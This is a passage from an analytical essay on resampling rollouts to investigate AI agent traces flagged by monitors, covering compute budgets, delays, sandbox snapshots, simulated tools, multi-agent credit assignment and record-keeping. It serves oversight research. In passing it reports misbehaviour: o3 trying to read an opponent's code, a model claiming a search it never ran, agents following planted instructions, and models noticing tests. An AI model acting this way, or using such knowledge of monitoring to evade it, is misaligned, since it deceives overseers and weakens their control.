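If monitors flag 0.1% of traces, fully analyzing them at 7,200 times the tokens of each trace adds 0.001 × 7,200, or about seven times the service's entire output. Drawing 30 rollouts from one position in each flagged trace adds 0.001 × 30 / 2, or 1.5% of that output.

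| Share of traces flagged | 100 rollouts at all 144 positions | 100 rollouts at two positions | 30 rollouts at one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 396 times | 5.5 times | 83% |
| 0.1% | 7.2 times | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.05% | 3.6 times | 5% | 0.75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0.0015% |

Anthropic's probe sent 5.5% of traffic to its second classifier, and the whole cascade flagged 0.05% for refusal. Even a light check therefore takes a lot of compute if it runs on every alarm from the probe, but a manageable amount if a second monitor filters the alarms first.

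With a budget of 1% of generation, an operator could fully analyze about 1.4 traces per million. The same budget would cover 100 rollouts at two positions in each of 100 traces per million, or 30 rollouts at one position in each of about 670. These figures assume flagged traces are of average length. If they are five times as long, with five times as many steps, checking a fixed number of positions takes five times as much generation, and a full analysis takes 25 times as much.

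An obvious way to choose positions is to sample where the model seems uncertain. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, tested a related idea. They used rollouts to help agents choose better actions, and checked whether these helped more when token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was high. On a fact-checking task, higher entropy went with more benefit for a Llama model (a correlation of 0.43) and less for Phi-3.5 (−0.16). In environments where the signal was strong, setting the trigger for rollouts in the wrong direction lowered success rates by 23 to 37 percentage points.

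That result suggests that a trigger tuned on one model and task may fail on another, but it doesn't show where rollouts explain the most, because the rollouts behind it were meant to improve actions. Li and colleagues collected their training data at randomly chosen steps to avoid building in an assumption about uncertainty. An operator could also resample one trace in 10,000 at random to find out what its monitors miss. Running 30 rollouts at one position in each of these traces would add 0.15% to compute.

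### How long a result takes

For a mathematics problem, enough hardware can make resampling about as fast as writing the original trace. An agent's rollouts also have to wait for its tools. A ten-minute test suite adds ten minutes to every rollout, however many GPUs run the model. If the agent has asked a person a question, the rollout can't continue until someone supplies an answer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. If a monitor raises an alarm at the end of a 45-minute run, typical rollouts from the midpoint will take about another 22 minutes.

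The slowest rollout can take much longer than a typical one. If 1% of rollouts take ten times as long, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. In the 45-minute example, the complete result would then take nearly four hours. Resampling an agent that has worked for days could require days of rollouts.

The operator could set a deadline instead, but discarding unfinished rollouts would bias the result if long runs tend to end differently. Reporting a range is safer. If 60 of 100 rollouts have ended in misconduct and five are still running at the deadline, the final count must be between 60 and 65, which is precise enough to detect a large effect.

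### Stopping at the next action

A shorter rollout ends when the model proposes its next action, before any tool runs. If each action in a trace takes about the same number of tokens, drawing R rollouts from the start of the reasoning for each action uses about R times as many tokens as the trace, however many actions it contains. Checking only a share h of the actions reduces the added tokens to about h × R times those in the trace.

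This check could be reserved for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Drawing 30 short rollouts before each of these would add 0.008 × 30, or 24%, to the compute used. Resampling only the 5% of them that another monitor rated most suspicious would reduce the added compute to 1.2%. The 0.8% estimate is based on Claude's ratings of individual calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so an agent that handles payments or customer email would probably have a higher share of irreversible calls.

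The delay would also be manageable. If the model typically writes 1,000 tokens before an action and generates 50 tokens per second, most short rollouts would finish in about 20 seconds. Few people would mind waiting a minute before an agent sends a contract.

Short rollouts show only what the agent would do next. An agent that does not delete a backup in one rollout might delete it two actions later, so the method can make a decision look less settled than it is. It can also miss an early action that makes misconduct more likely much later, such as o3's attempt to read its opponent's code.

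*Divergent Paths* (2026) tested how much the last decision matters in agents that gather medical evidence and then give a diagnosis. It took ten runs from each of 20 scenarios with mixed outcomes and resampled only the final diagnosis, ten times per run. The earlier part of the run mostly determined the diagnosis, but for weaker models the final step was close to a coin flip in a substantial minority of runs. Short rollouts can identify those runs. In the others, the cause lies earlier in the run, and finding it requires rollouts that use tools.

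### Choosing a fair comparison

To save compute, an investigator might draw a single batch of rollouts from before a suspicious step and compare it with what the agent did. Shah explains that this can be misleading because resampling a step also redraws every later decision, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to change the outcome.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) illustrates the problem with an artificial four-step agent. One step retrieves information, and a later step acts on it correctly 90% of the time. The other two steps have no effect. In a run with an outcome score of 1, resampling from the irrelevant first step and resampling from the retrieval step both give an average score of 0.50, so the two steps seem equally important.

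A second batch solves the problem. In Mahale's example, the expected score starts at 0.50, stays there after the irrelevant first step, rises to 0.95 after the retrieval, stays there after the other irrelevant step, and reaches 1 after the final action. The differences between consecutive scores are 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05, which correctly single out the retrieval. Du and colleagues use an advantage measure that makes the same comparison.

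*SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related bias in the training of search agents. If a system selects a branch because of the branch's own score, that branch's outcome isn't comparable with outcomes from newly sampled branches. A trace that a monitor has flagged is also a selected branch, so an investigator should compare two fresh batches and leave the flagged outcome out of both.

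Which step to examine also depends on what the result will be used for. Shah's method picks the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically significant effect, which is roughly the last chance to change the outcome. In 60 simulated runs of Mahale's agent, this was always the final action. Mahale's alternative, which keeps the random draws behind later decisions fixed, picked the retrieval step in 52 of the 60 runs. An operator deciding where to block an agent needs to know the last point at which to intervene, while a developer trying to fix the fault would learn more from the retrieval step.

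### Copying the agent's environment

Cutting a transcript back to an earlier sentence doesn't undo what the agent did after that sentence. A coding agent may have edited files, installed software and left programs running. Each rollout therefore needs its own copy of the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works, as it was at that point. The files and running programs must be restored from the same moment, because a program may rely on files that the agent later changed.

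*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) made snapshots of an agent's memory and files much faster by saving only what had changed since the previous snapshot. In its coding tests, about 12% of memory and 0.005% of file data changed between steps. Saving a snapshot took 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent was waiting for the language model anyway, and restoring one took an average of 1.86 milliseconds. Two existing systems took 840 to 1,072 milliseconds to save a snapshot and 425 to 644 to restore one.

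The system can also start up to 64 copies from one snapshot, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds for each. At 5.1 milliseconds, making the 14,400 copies for a full *Thought Anchors*-style analysis would take 73 seconds of machine time, compared with 1.7 hours at 425 milliseconds. The copies would still use memory and processor time while their rollouts ran, but making them is no longer a serious obstacle.

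The operator can't know in advance which agent will raise an alarm, so they must save a snapshot of every agent after each action that changes something. Dong and colleagues' software deletes snapshots that a search can no longer use. A monitor can't rule out snapshots this way because any of them might turn out to matter, so the operator has to decide how long to keep them all.

### Tools that affect the outside world

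A snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include a customer's database, a website or someone's inbox. If an agent's tools are live and half of its rollouts send an email, 100 rollouts send 50 real emails. Shah's software avoids this by using mock tools, so it only works where someone has built them.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, faced the same problem at OpenAI. They resampled the next response in past conversations to forecast how a new model would behave after release. For coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, they had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

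The researchers then showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers resampled the model that had produced the original runs, the rates of misbehavior were also similar to those in real use.

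This is encouraging for forecasts across many runs, but investigating a single run requires more of the simulator. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run is a less useful guide when the new one takes a very different path. Those are the rollouts that show what would have happened without a given step. The budget formula also leaves out the compute the simulator uses.

A poor reproduction of the environment can distort the result. The largest error in the group's forecasts for chat was for a model using a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The group predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, and have since fixed the difference they consider the main source. Comparing two batches can cancel an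 error that affects both equally, but if the simulation almost never produces the behavior, neither batch will contain enough cases to compare.

A model may also behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation. This wasn't a major problem in chat, where a detector classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of cases from traditional evaluations. In a long agent run, the model has more chances to notice something odd, such as a file whose contents differ between two simulated readings.

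### Agents that influence one another

Resampling one agent becomes harder when other agents respond to it. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent acted as a coordinator and handed out tasks, which others often subdivided and passed on. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a task that traced back to this coordinator.

An investigator who resamples the coordinator can keep the other agents' messages unchanged, but those messages may no longer make sense once the coordinator writes something different. The alternative is to rerun all the agents. If each of about 1,300 transcripts has 2 million tokens, 100 reruns of the second half of the incident would generate 130 billion tokens. At $10 per million, that would cost $1.3 million, more than three times what METR estimates it spent on its whole investigation, and it would test only one starting point.

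Two agents can also share responsibility for a failure that happens only if both make a mistake. Resampling either one can prevent the failure, so each appears fully responsible, and their effects add up to about twice the true total. For steps within one run, Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over many combinations of fixed and resampled steps. This worked in a test with two interacting steps, but the number of combinations doubles with each added step. Applying the method to hundreds of agents would require grouping them first.

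### Who could run the rollouts

Often no single company has everything needed for a rollout. The model's developer has the weights and the raw reasoning, while the customer has the tools, the files and a record of the whole task. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from customers' agents into sessions. A developer can still resample the next action from a single request if that request contains the full conversation, but it can't continue the rollout past that action without the customer's tools.

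Outside monitors have even less access. Williams and colleagues note that the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models isn't public. When they graded misbehavior in resampled public conversations without that reasoning, the average forecast was off by a factor of 3.1, compared with 2.5 with it. The difference was not statistically significant, so outsiders may be able to estimate how often a model misbehaves without seeing its reasoning. However, measuring the effect of a sentence in the reasoning requires both the text and permission to resume from the middle of it.

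### Three designs compared

An operator could resample at every step, only before high-stakes actions, or only after an alarm. The table uses the estimates above.

| When to resample | Added compute | Delay | Decision that the result could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 7,200 times with full rollouts; over 700 times if they stop at the next of ten actions | Seconds to hours at each step | Whether to watch the agent more closely |
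| Before irreversible actions | 24% with 30 short rollouts | Under a minute or so for most actions | Whether to ask for approval |
| After an alarm on 0.1% of traces | 1.5% for 30 rollouts at one position; 10% for 100 at two positions | Minutes to days | How many agents to pause, and what to fix |

Resampling at every step is the hardest option to justify, and cheaper compute wouldn't help much. Someone would still have to define the harmful outcomes in advance and have a judge check every rollout for them. A step that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 5% is a reason to watch an agent more closely, but 100 rollouts are too few to measure such a change reliably. Probes already give a similar warning with almost no extra compute.

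Before an irreversible action, an operator can run a small batch of rollouts to estimate how typical the action is. If only 3 of 30 rollouts propose the same payment, the true rate is probably between 2% and 27%, and the operator has good reason to ask a person to confirm it. If all 30 propose it, the operator learns little, because the agent could be following either a user's request or a planted instruction. Where someone is available, asking for approval every time would also cost less than resampling. Anthropic estimates that a person is involved in some way in 73% of tool calls by customers' agents. Resampling before an action therefore makes most sense for agents that work unattended and can tolerate a short delay.

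After an alarm, the operator can pause the agent before looking for the cause, so the delay from resampling matters much less. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company doing this. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs. Rollouts could help with these later decisions by showing whether a stated motive had any effect, though they weren't needed to justify the pause.

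The Decoder reports that a full investigation of the kind METR proposes could take weeks or months, so even a rollout that takes a day would be fast enough. The investigation would examine whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. Rollouts with altered prompts or a retrained model could test both.

All of this depends on what the operator has saved. Besides the model and a copy of its environment, an investigator needs the exact prompt, tool definitions and message history at each decision. Mahale's method also requires a record of the random draws. Since August 2, 2026, people in the EU have had a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems. But the EU postponed the logging rules that would help support such explanations until December 2, 2027. Until then, providers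 largely decide for themselves whether to keep the records resampling would need.
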